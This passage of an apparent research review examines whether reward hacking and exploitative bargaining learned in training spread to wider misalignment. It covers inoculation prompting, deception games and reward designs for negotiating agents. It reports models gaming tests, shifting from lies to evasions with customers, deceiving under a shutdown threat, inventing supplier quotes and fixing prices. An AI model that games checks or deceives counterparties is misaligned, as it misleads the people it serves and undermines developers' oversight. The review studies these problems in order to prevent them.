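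The models also cheated more in new settings, including one where they faced a strong chess program. But they scored close to zero on Anthropic's six misalignment tests, except for one that Kimi had sometimes failed before training. Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to provoke misalignment by telling a model that cheating was evil and strictly forbidden. The model cheated less for a short time, then returned to its earlier level, and it behaved no worse elsewhere.

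Yudelson and Ivanov's explanation is that the models learned a set of tricks and not a general disposition to exploit. In unfamiliar settings, the models often tried the first exploit they thought of and gave up if it failed, whereas a model with that disposition would presumably have kept looking. Both models did develop emergent misalignment after imitating insecure code, so they were capable of it. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that the invented documents in the Anthropic study may have taught its model to treat "reward hacking" as a single trait, perhaps that of a malicious character. They also acknowledge that their own training may have been too weak.

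Together, these studies are good evidence that cheating spreads to similar tasks. Whether it spreads to sabotage or framing a colleague seems to depend on the model and how it learned to cheat.

### Why permission can limit the spread

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, illustrate the method with a harmless example. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals, and it learned both habits. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to each training example and removed it after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

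They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model's general behaviour. We can see why with some invented numbers. Let p be the probability that a model cheats, and measure its tendency to cheat by the log-odds:

$$z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose a model cheats 1% of the time before training and 99% of the time after. Its log-odds of cheating, z, rise from −4.6 to 4.6, a change of 9.2. If permission to cheat is enough to make the model cheat 90% of the time before training, z starts at 2.2 and has to rise by only 2.4 to reach the same final rate. Training then changes the model much less, so less of the tendency to cheat should remain when developers remove the permission.

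In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that, consistent with this account, instructions that made the original model misbehave more tended to work better as inoculations, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases they tested. In the fifth, the model had not learned to follow instructions, and none of the prompts made it cheat. Even so, training with two of the four prompts left that model writing more correct programs than before, although every training example was a cheat.

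Wichers and colleagues used prompts that asked for the cheating itself, and the trained models cheated less. Tan and colleagues instead used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets, including one of reward hacks. Their models still learned the narrow behaviour in the examples but gave far fewer misaligned answers elsewhere. Tan and colleagues think the prompt accounts for the bad intent that the model would otherwise infer from the examples.

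Both of those papers trained models by imitation. In reinforcement learning, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that permission to cheat reduced the final misalignment by 75% to 90%, although the model cheated more than 99% of the time. Jose and Stastny confirmed the effect by telling models that reward hacking "is considered aligned behavior in this case". Their inoculated models cheated but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues did not confirm the effect. On two of their tests, the most misaligned models had received inoculation prompts, but the rates of misalignment were low and uncertain.

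Inoculation prompting is also sensitive to wording. When Wichers and colleagues tried to stop a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers, an instruction to "behave as if" the user was right worked much better than one to "respond as if" they were. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often fail to bring out the unwanted behaviour, perhaps because the model refuses harmful requests. Tan and colleagues found that some later instructions, such as "You write insecure code", could still bring out the broader misalignment.

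A model's stated approval of cheating doesn't have the same effect as permission to cheat. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55, higher than without the documents.

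Jose and Stastny had more success with a second set of documents, which claimed that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences. A model trained on these documents reasoned more in terms of consequences once it had learned to cheat. They conclude that documents can add a link between two traits more easily than they can override an existing one, such as the link between cheating and being untrustworthy.

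### From graders to counterparties

Cheating a faulty test wrongs the developer, who wanted a working program. In a negotiation, exploiting the counterparty harms the counterparty, while the developer may be pleased with the result. This could therefore spread to other behaviour less than cheating a test does, because the agent is doing what its developer asked. It could also spread more, because the agent is rewarded for harming someone.

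If existing associations matter as much as Jose and Stastny suggest, how far exploitation spreads should depend on the tactic. In the text that models learn from, bluffing at poker is part of playing well, while inventing a supplier's quote is a kind of fraud. Training a model to invent quotes should therefore affect its other behaviour more than training it to bluff, even if both tactics earn the same reward. These studies did not test this.

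There is some evidence that rewarding an AI for harming people can lead it to misbehave in other ways. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports broad misalignment after reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded bad advice. In that case harm was the goal, whereas a seller who overcharges a hurried buyer wants the money. The paper also reports that 200 good examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, so at least some of this damage is easy to repair.

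Experiments that reward profit have mostly looked for dishonesty in the task the model trained on, as *Moloch's Bargain* did with sales pitches. *Used Car Salesbots?* trained an 8-billion-parameter model on its own bargaining profit as a buyer, a seller or both. The model got better deals and became less honest about the prices it would accept. When both sides trained together, the total surplus fell below what untrained models achieved. Every possible deal in these scenarios was worth making, so the loss must have come from negotiations that failed. The study measured honesty only during bargaining, so it doesn't show whether the model would also mislead someone who asked it for help.

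### Honesty after training on games of deception

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, tested for dishonesty outside the training games. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on three games in which one side tries to stay hidden and the other players try to identify it. In Werewolves, for example, two werewolves pose as villagers while the village votes on whom to execute. The model first learned to imitate the winning turns of stronger models, then learned by reinforcement from its wins and losses against Gemma 3 27B.

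He and colleagues then tested the model in 290 conversations in which it acted as an assistant with a reason to hide something, such as a known fault in a product's zipper. The table shows the share of conversations in which it told the truth, concealed or evaded it (a partial lie), or stated a falsehood.

| Stage of training | Truthful | Partial lie | Falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
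| After imitation | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 steps of reinforcement learning | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 steps | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

Reinforcement learning did not make the model significantly less truthful, but it shifted how the model deceived people, from falsehoods to evasions. Similarly, in the games, the hidden side stated fewer falsehoods about the facts and more often accused players it knew to be innocent. Vague suspicions are harder to refute than outright false statements, which can be checked against the record of the game.

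This looks more like a tactic spreading than a greater willingness to deceive. That is only partly reassuring, because a customer may find an evasion harder to detect than a lie. The evidence also comes from only one small model, and another language model played the human and judged the answers. Part of the change may have come from learning the honest role, because the same model learned both roles.

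The games also give an unusually clear case of competence and exploitation coming apart. He and colleagues tested the model on six games, half of them new to it, against Gemma and against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had never faced:

| Role and opponent | Win rate after imitation | After 180 steps of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the hidden side, Gemma | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Finding the hidden side, Qwen | 40.8% | 57.2% |
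| Hiding, Gemma | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hiding, Qwen | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Against the new opponent, the model kept all of its gains at finding deceivers but none of its gains at deceiving, apparently because it had learned what Gemma in particular would believe. Yet its shift from falsehood to evasion also appeared in conversations that involved neither opponent, so a tactic can spread to settings where nobody has shown that it works.

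### Does a model treat a game as separate?

People who bluff at poker don't usually lie to their colleagues. A model might similarly learn to deceive only where the rules allow it, or it might learn that winning justifies deceit and deceive wherever there is something to win.

Studies of models without special competitive training give some support to each view. In *Lying to Win* (2026), three models never deceived in a game with no stakes, and adding competition by telling them that they could lose raised the rate to at most 1.28%. A threat of shutdown raised it to 26.72% for one model and 42% for another, but GPT-4o still never deceived. The bidding agents in *Evolving Deception* (2026), by contrast, deceived at rates above 84% even though their instructions didn't mention deception. Explicit permission made them deceive more often but did not help them win.

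Honesty can also carry over into competition. *When Agents Collude* (2026) found that general training in honesty reduced deception in a simulated insider-trading task that the models had not seen. The models therefore did not completely separate competitive conduct from ordinary conduct. But this doesn't show that deceit learned in a game will spread beyond it.

To tell the two readings apart, a researcher could train three copies of a model on the same bargaining game. The first could profit from lies. The second would play a version where the other side checks every claim, so lies earn nothing. The third could profit from lies, but its instructions would say that both players had agreed to allow bluffing. The researcher would then test all three in situations outside the game where a lie would help them and nothing mentions bluffing or winning, such as the conversation about the faulty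 zipper.

If the first copy were as honest as the second in those situations, that would favour the view that models keep their conduct in games separate from their conduct elsewhere. If the first copy lied more, the third would help explain why. If the third were as honest as the second, that would suggest that deceit spreads when the model treats it as misconduct, as inoculation prompting seems to imply. If the third lied as much as the first, that would be much stronger evidence that the model had learned to put winning above honesty, since even an agreement to bluff had not confined the lying to the game. He and colleagues did not train a copy on games without deception, so their results can't distinguish the effect of learning to deceive from the effect of learning to win.

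## How can a training environment measure the difference and pay for competence?

A researcher can measure how much of an agent's reward depends on other people's errors by repeating the same task with a counterparty who makes fewer of them. Correcting the reward is harder than measuring the difference, because some of the obvious corrections still favour seller B.

### Changing only the counterparty

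Suppose an agent earns an average of R_weak from weak counterparties and R_careful from careful ones, with the same goods, costs and rules. Then

$$R_{\text{weak}} = \underbrace{R_{\text{careful}}}_{\text{would remain}} + \underbrace{(R_{\text{weak}} - R_{\text{careful}})}_{\text{depended on weakness}}$$

For seller B's sale to a hurried buyer, the two parts are 1.80 and 5.20. For seller A, the second part is zero.

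Counterparties can be weak because they lack skill, time or information, and a researcher can vary these one at a time by giving the buyer a stronger model, more rounds and more room to reason, or the item's true value. If the agent's profit falls once the buyer can check the agent's claims, some of that profit probably came from false claims. When the researcher gives the buyer more time to think, the buyer should still need the goods just as urgently. Otherwise the researcher would not be able to tell whether the buyer had accepted a bad deal out of real need or carelessness.

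The combined effect of two remedies may differ from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the hurried buyer would refuse to pay 13 if it had either more time or a note saying that the item is worth 10. Each remedy alone cuts B's profit by 5.20, and the two cuts add up to 10.40, which is more than B earned. The researcher therefore has to test the remedies together as well as separately.

A stronger buyer may also bargain harder, which would reduce even an honest seller's profit. To allow for this, the researcher can test the trained agent and its untrained version against the same careful buyer. Any improvement from training in that test didn't come from the buyer's carelessness.

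A training environment can also withhold information from the agent. Hiding the record of past hands from AlphaExploitem more than halved its winnings, which showed how much they depended on recognising its opponent. Hiding the signs of a buyer's hurry would show how much of a seller's profit came from choosing whom to overcharge. Nobody seems to have tried this with a negotiating model.

### Scoring both sides of the same negotiations

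Tabacof and Joglekar gave each of their sellers the same 1,152 negotiations, with the same private preferences on both sides, so no seller had easier cases than another. They also recorded what each buyer gained. The table shows how training changed each seller's results in negotiations where both the untrained and trained versions made a deal. Each party's benefit runs from 0 to 1.

| Seller size and training step size | Seller's change | Buyer's change | Combined change |
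|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion parameters, standard | +0.065 | −0.057 | +0.008 |
| 31 billion, standard | +0.078 | −0.072 | +0.005 |
| 12 billion, tripled | +0.077 | −0.042 | +0.035 |
| 31 billion, tripled | +0.080 | −0.039 | +0.042 |
| 2.3 billion, ten times standard | +0.105 | −0.105 | 0.000 |

The two versions of the largest seller improved by almost the same amount, but buyers lost nearly twice as much to the version trained with the standard step size. The smallest seller improved most in these negotiations, and its entire gain came from the buyers. A trainer who recorded only the seller's reward would miss the buyers' losses.

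These comparisons are only suggestive, because Tabacof and Joglekar trained each version once and chose this analysis after seeing the results. A buyer's loss also doesn't prove that the buyer made a mistake. The untrained seller may have conceded too much, in which case the buyer lost only the benefit of those excess concessions.

Bergemann and colleagues measured one kind of mistake directly, by counting how often the opponent accepted a deal that left it worse off. These acceptances stayed close to zero throughout training, so they can't explain much of what the models earned. Their agents had to use a separate command to make a binding offer, so a computer could record every offer and acceptance without interpreting the conversation.

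### Unfamiliar partners and trained attackers

An agent may also do well only because it has learned its training partners' habits. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes more than 50 simulated environments and 250 test scenarios designed to detect this. Researchers can train their agents in an environment for as long as they like, but the agents do not meet the "background population" until the test.

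Some tests put a few strangers among a majority of the trained agents, to see whether the group keeps cooperating. Others put a few trained agents among a majority of strangers, to see whether they can fit in with established conventions. The main score is the trained agents' average reward. Agapiou and colleagues suggest also measuring the strangers' average reward, which would fall if the trained agents harmed them. The total reward across all players doesn't work as a general measure, because in a zero-sum game it is always zero.

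Unfamiliar partners can still be weak. AlphaExploitem won plenty from weak poker players it had never met, so a test with unfamiliar partners alone would have made it look generally strong. An agent that earns high rewards from familiar weak partners may have memorised their habits. If the weak partners are unfamiliar, high rewards suggest a broader ability to find mistakes. The tester also needs careful partners to learn what the agent can do without mistakes to exploit. Test partners become weaker relative to the agents as training methods improve, and *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) proposes adding newer agents to the background populations over time.

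Even strong, unfamiliar partners may not look for an agent's weaknesses. Ding's thesis *Reinforcement Learning* tested for such weaknesses in the video game *Street Fighter* by freezing trained agents and training a new attacker against each. One method trained a league of agents, some of which specialised in beating the others. Its best left-hand player was rated 1,682, compared with 1,082 for the best from a simpler method in which the two sides just trained against each other. The league's player was still almost as easy to exploit. New attackers eventually beat it 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the player from the simpler method and 99% for an agent that had trained only against the game's built-in opponent.

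### Judging decisions instead of results

Chess ratings normally depend on results, so a player can gain points because an opponent blundered. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) instead rates players by the quality of their moves. A chess program estimates the value of each available move, and the method compares the player's choice with those estimates.

Their model allows for the fact that some choices are harder than others. Let δ_i be how much worse move i is than the best move, measured in pawns and scaled down when one side is far ahead. The probability p_i that a player chooses move i satisfies

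$$p_i = p_0^{\,1/y_i}, \qquad y_i = e^{-(\delta_i/s)^c}$$

where p₀ is the probability of choosing the best move and all the probabilities add up to 1. A player with a small s notices small differences between moves, and c describes how consistently the player avoids the worse ones. For players rated about 2400, a strong master's level, s is about 0.10. If such a player has two moves to choose from and one is 0.10 pawns worse, the model predicts that the player will choose the better one about two-thirds of the time.

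In chess games from 2006 to 2009, players rated about 2700 chose the program's preferred move 56.3% of the time, with an average scaled error of 0.056 pawns. Players rated about 1900 chose it 45.0% of the time, with an average scaled error of 0.125 pawns.

Judging moves also provides more data, since 50 games, a busy year for a professional, contain about 1,500 important decisions (Regan, 2012). The international chess federation uses Regan's system to look for cheating, according to *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026). The system flags players whose moves match a program's choices far more often than their skill would predict, although checking many players at many events will produce some false alarms.

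An opponent's blunder doesn't directly improve a player's score under this method, because the player still has to find a good reply. But opponents influence which decisions a player faces. Regan and Haworth leave out positions where one side is more than three pawns ahead, which removes many of the decisions that follow a serious blunder. Their program was only about as strong as the best players it judged, so it must sometimes have counted a good move as an error. It also assumes a strong reply, so it lowers a player's score for setting a trap that would work only on a weak opponent. This is reasonable for measuring competence, but it gives no credit for judging an opponent correctly.

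Bargaining has no equivalent of a chess program to judge each move, but Cosentino and colleagues argue for examining how agents negotiate, because results alone are easy to over-interpret. Bergemann and colleagues included a simple check of this kind in their reward. It penalized an agent for accepting an offer worse than one it had already rejected, or for proposing terms worse than those its opponent had turned down. An agent could pass this check and still accept a deal at a loss, so consistency is a weak measure of how well it negotiates.

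### Removing luck but not mistakes

Luck makes all these comparisons slower. In one poker match, the program Claudico lost heavily to professional players over 80,000 hands, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) presents a method that needs less than a tenth as many hands to reach the same confidence.

In simplified form, the method adjusts a player's result after each random event:

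$$\text{adjusted result} = \text{actual result} + \sum\big(\text{expected value before} - \text{estimated value after}\big)$$

Suppose a player has an 80% chance of winning a pot of 100 chips before the dealer turns over the last card. The adjusted result is 100 + (80 − 100) = 80 if the player wins and 0 + (80 − 0) = 80 if the player loses. The method adjusts for a player's own random choices in the same way if the researcher knows the player's strategy, and it also accounts for the other cards the player could have held.

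The adjustments average to zero even if the estimated values are poor, as long as the researcher fixes the estimates in advance and uses the correct probabilities. A player therefore can't raise its expected score by trying to exploit the adjustments. Researchers now use the method to test language models at poker. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports that 5,000 hands scored with one version of the method were as informative as about 150,000 hands scored without it.

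AIVAT gives a more precise estimate of what an agent earns from a particular opponent, but the estimate still includes gains from that opponent's mistakes. If the opponent put chips into the pot that it should have kept, the adjusted 80 includes them. A tester therefore still needs a careful opponent for comparison.

Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, show that choosing the estimates after seeing the results can produce false conclusions. Using 10,000 hands from an experiment with the poker program Pluribus, they adjusted the estimates until every player seemed to have won more than two big blinds per hand. The players can't all have won, and even a tenth of a big blind per hand is an immense win rate. By changing the estimates, Kim and Sandholm also produced overwhelming statistical evidence both that each player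 had won and that the same player had lost. They advise fixing the estimates before collecting the data.

The same advice applies to estimating what a careful buyer would have paid, because a developer who could choose that price afterwards could make almost any seller look competent.

### The two sellers under different rewards

The earlier example of sellers A and B shows what changing the reward can do. Half their buyers are hurried, the item costs 6 to supply, and it is worth 10 to every buyer.

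| Average reward per sale | Seller A | Seller B | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from all buyers | 2.00 | 4.40 | B |
| Profit minus any loss to the buyer | 2.00 | 2.90 | B |
| Profit from careful buyers only | 2.00 | 1.80 | A |
| Surplus | 4.00 | 4.00 | Tie |

The second row applies the idea of subtracting the counterparty's regret. In a two-player zero-sum game, this works well. In the notation of the payoff identity, the reward becomes

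$$u(x,y) - [\,u(x,y) - m(x)\,] = m(x)$$

which is the agent's payoff against a best response. The agent earns the same whether its actual opponent is weak or strong, so it has no reason to develop habits that work only on weak ones. However, the trainer has to estimate the best response, usually by training an attacker, and the agent might learn to hide its weaknesses where the attacker doesn't look.

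Subtracting regret works less well when the parties trade. The hurried buyer who pays 13 would have done 3 better by refusing. Subtracting 3 from B's profit of 7 leaves 4, still twice what A earns. At a price of 9.50, the buyer does better by buying than by refusing, so the trainer would subtract nothing. The trainer should instead subtract how much more the buyer paid than a careful buyer would have, which reduces B's reward on a hurried sale from 7 to 1.80. This proposal depends on a good estimate of the careful price.

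Adjusting rewards for a scenario's difficulty doesn't solve the problem either. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained models with rewards based on what was reasonably attainable in each scenario and role. This makes a modest profit on a difficult sale comparable with a large profit on an easy one. But within one scenario, a better outcome for the agent always earns a higher reward, so a price of 13 would still earn more than a price of 8.

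### Paying a trader for foresight

For a trading agent, the trainer can value each trade at a later fair price. The simplest reward is D(F₁ − P), where P is the price of the trade, F₁ is the later fair price, and D is 1 for a purchase and −1 for a sale. Like profit, this rewards the agent for other traders' errors. If the agent sells a confused buyer a share for 10.50 that was worth 10.00 both before and after the trade, it receives a reward of 0.50.

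The trainer could instead compare two fair prices, one at the time of the trade (F₀) and one later, and charge the agent for overpaying without rewarding it for a bargain:

$$r = D(F_1 - F_0) - \max\big(0,\; D(P - F_0)\big)$$

The sale to the confused buyer now earns nothing. An agent that pays 10.05 for a share worth 10.00, which later becomes worth 10.08, earns the 0.08 rise in value minus the 0.05 it overpaid, or 0.03. This proposal rewards anticipating a change in value.

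The proposal would still reward a trader for reading the news a second before everyone else. A large trader could also raise its reward by buying more and pushing up the later price. Calculating the reward only after a contract pays out would prevent this manipulation, unless the trader could influence the event. The proposal also gives no reward for posting offers that other people find useful, so it would suit a forecaster better than a market maker. The prediction-market studies found that the choice of fair price can also change who appears skilled.

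### Paying for surplus

Rewarding an agent for total surplus removes its incentive to overcharge, because a higher price only transfers surplus from the buyer to the seller. The agent can still increase its reward by closing deals that would otherwise fail, or by logrolling, in which each side concedes on issues that matter more to the other.

This reward doesn't teach an agent to protect its own side. Sellers A and B would earn the same as a seller who gave the item away. A company is unlikely to want such a seller, so its trainer might count the buyer's gain at less than full weight:

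$$r = \text{seller's profit} + w \times \text{buyer's gain}, \qquad 0 \leq w \leq 1$$

In our example, this gives A an average of 2 + 2w and B an average of 4.40 − 0.40w. B stays ahead for every weight below 1, and at 1 they tie. Giving the buyer's outcome some weight makes overcharging less profitable, but a weight below 1 can't change the ranking of two sellers who create the same surplus.

The trainer must also decide whose gains count. Suppose two vending machines each pay $1 for a drink and have 100 potential customers between them, of whom 60 value a drink at $4 and 40 at $2.50. The owners could compete and charge $2, or agree to charge $3:

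| Price | Drinks sold | Owners' combined profit | Customers' combined gain | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 100 | $100 | $140 | $240 |
| $3 | 60 | $120 | $60 | $180 |

If the trainer adds up only the gains of the two parties to the agreement, fixing prices earns $20 more. When customers are counted too, the total is lower with price fixing than without it. Agapiou and colleagues' measure of the effect on strangers could help detect such agreements, but only if the simulation includes everyone the agreements affect.

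Surplus is also hard to calculate outside a simulation, because people have private values and may misreport them. In a simulation the trainer can specify those values, but small scoring errors still matter. In Tabacof and Joglekar's negotiations, agents sometimes agreed on a term under the wrong name, such as "delivery day" instead of "delivery", and the scoring program ignored it.

### Paying for what the agent adds

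When many agents share one total, each needs to know what its own actions contributed. A difference reward compares the total with what it would have been without the agent's action:

$$r_i = G(\text{all actions}) - G(\text{all actions except } i\text{'s})$$

G is the total that the trainer wants to raise. The second term doesn't depend on what agent *i* does, so the agent can raise its reward only by raising G. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls this the "wonderful life" reward, and *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) compares it to asking what would have happened if the agent "had never existed".

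Difference rewards can speed up learning. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* tested them on agents choosing which night of the week to visit a bar, where the benefit depends on how many others go. Agents that each received the group's total reward eventually found the best arrangement, but they took five times as long as agents with difference rewards in one version of the problem and more than 30 times as long in another. They were slower because the other agents' behaviour obscured the effect of each agent's own choice on the total.

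The result also depends on who else is present. If seller B is the only seller, each sale adds a surplus of 4. If seller A would otherwise have served the same buyer, B adds nothing. A also adds nothing when B is present, even though together they create 4. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) shows that this dependence is unavoidable when agents interact. The Shapley value, a standard way of sharing credit, averages each agent's added surplus over the orders in which the agents could arrive. The first seller to arrive adds 4 and the second adds 0, so each receives 2.

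Researchers have begun using similar methods on teams of language models. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses them to stop agents from taking credit for a teammate's work. It avoids generating a new conversation for every comparison, which would take too much compute. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) mentions another method, running the task again without a single message to measure that message's contribution.

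That last method could also measure how much an agent gains from a lie. A researcher could repeat a negotiation without the invented quote and see how much of the discount remained. This would help with cases like Claude Opus 5.5's cheaper sodas, where a new supplier might have offered a low price anyway. Researchers developed these methods for teams that share a goal, so using them to measure exploitation is a proposal.

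### Paying for a better forecast

A trainer who wants to reward forecasting doesn't need anyone to lose a bet. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes a market in which a sponsor pays for improvements to a shared forecast. Anyone can replace the current probability with a new one. When the outcome is known, they receive the score of their new forecast minus the score of the one they replaced. With a logarithmic score, this is

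$$\text{payment} = b \ln\frac{\text{new probability of what happened}}{\text{old probability of what happened}}$$

where b sets the size of the payments. Moving the forecast from 0.5 to 0.8 earns b ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47b if the event happens. If it doesn't, the probability assigned to what happened has fallen from 0.5 to 0.2, and the forecaster loses 0.92b. The move therefore pays on average only if the true chance is above about 66%. Forecasters who want to maximise their expected payment should report what they believe.

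The sponsor pays for the improvement, so Milgrom and Stokey's no-trade theorem is no obstacle here. If a second forecaster moves the probability from 0.8 to 0.95 and the event happens, the two together receive b ln(0.95/0.5) = 0.64b, the same as one person would receive for making the whole move from 0.5. Starting from 0.5, the sponsor can never lose more than 0.69b.

However, the rule rewards forecasters for correcting other people's mistakes. Suppose the first forecaster wrongly moves the probability from 0.5 to 0.2, and the second moves it to 0.8. If the event happens, the second receives 1.39b. The sponsor provides 0.47b of this, and the first forecaster loses the other 0.92b. An agent that could mislead others into making bad forecasts would profit by correcting those forecasts.

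A trainer can avoid this by scoring every agent's forecast against the same starting point. Both forecasters would then start from 0.5, and the second would earn 0.47b whatever the first had done. The trainer would have to hide each agent's forecast from the other, or the second could earn the same reward by copying a good first forecast. Real markets can't easily hide forecasts, because people learn from each other's prices, but a training environment can.

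### Keeping frauds in the training

An agent rewarded only for its results with careful, honest partners might be helpless against careless or dishonest ones. Claude Opus 4.8's losses to fraudulent suppliers are a good reason to keep such counterparties in the environment.

The reward can still treat resisting a fraud differently from committing one. In the earlier example, an agent saves $200 by refusing a fraudulent fee and another $200 by inventing a quote. If the trainer subtracts any discount that a well-informed supplier would not have given, the agent still earns $200 for the refusal but nothing for the invented quote. We don't know whether a model would learn to resist fraud without also learning to commit it. The agent should also meet honest suppliers whose deals look unusual, so that it loses money if it treats everyone as a cheat.

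Refusing a bad deal must also earn more reward than accepting one, so Bergemann and colleagues propose penalizing deals made at a loss.

Weak but honest partners are also useful because an agent trained only against strong players may not learn to spot mistakes well enough. Murgoci and colleagues compared AlphaExploitem with a similar program that had trained only against strong versions of itself. In Leduc hold'em, AlphaExploitem won about 1 big blind per hand from the weak players used in its training, while the other program won about 0.5. In Kuhn poker, the figures were 0.38 and 0.03.

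### A protocol that records each part

The following protocol combines methods that researchers have used separately. Before training starts, the trainer fixes the scenarios, each party's private values and the behaviour of the careful counterparties. The agent then meets weak, careful and fraudulent partners in the same scenarios, and the trainer keeps some partners of each kind for testing. The trainer records these measures separately:

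| Measure | How to obtain it | What researchers have tried |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from careful partners | Use partners the agent has never met | Tests with stronger, unfamiliar models |
| Extra profit from weak partners | Subtract the profit in matched scenarios with careful partners | Comparisons between models, but not as a correction to the reward |
| Surplus and each party's share | Add up gains using known private values | Tabacof and Joglekar, among others |
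| Effect on outsiders | Compare their rewards with and without the agent | Proposed by Agapiou and colleagues |
| Lies | Compare what the agent said with what it knew | Andon Labs' reviews of simulated businesses |
| Value of each lie | Repeat the negotiation without it | Similar methods for teams, but not for lies |

Liang and Xu show that recording how long agreement takes is also useful. They calculate the share of the possible surplus that the parties achieve, with and without accounting for delay. They also compare the models with rational bargainers, who should agree within two rounds whenever a good deal exists.

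The trainer could reward the agent for profit up to what a careful partner would have allowed, and subtract a small fraction of any profit above that. With a careful price of 7.80 and a deduction of 10%, selling to a hurried buyer at 13 would earn a reward of 1.80 − 0.52 = 1.28. Selling at 7.80 would earn 1.80 from either kind of buyer, so the agent would gain nothing from learning to recognise hurry. Lies would need a separate penalty, because a lie that fails doesn't affect the price. This reward is a proposal, and it could fail if the agent found a way to influence the trainer's estimate of the careful price.

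After training, the trainer freezes the agent and tests attack and defence separately. The attack test uses games such as poker, where the players have agreed to exploit each other's errors, and measures how much of the available winnings the agent takes from weak players it has never met. If the trainer also wants to train this ability, the instructions can state that the game allows exploitation. This might limit the spread of exploitation to other behaviour, as inoculation prompting did for reward hacking.

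The defence test has two parts. First, the agent faces unfamiliar frauds who try to cheat it, mixed with honest partners whom it should not turn away. Second, the trainer freezes the agent and trains a new attacker against it, as researchers have done in Go and fighting games. If the agent negotiates, the attacker would be rewarded for how much less the agent earns against it than against a careful partner. The trainer should repeat this with several attackers and more training time before concluding that the agent is hard to exploit.
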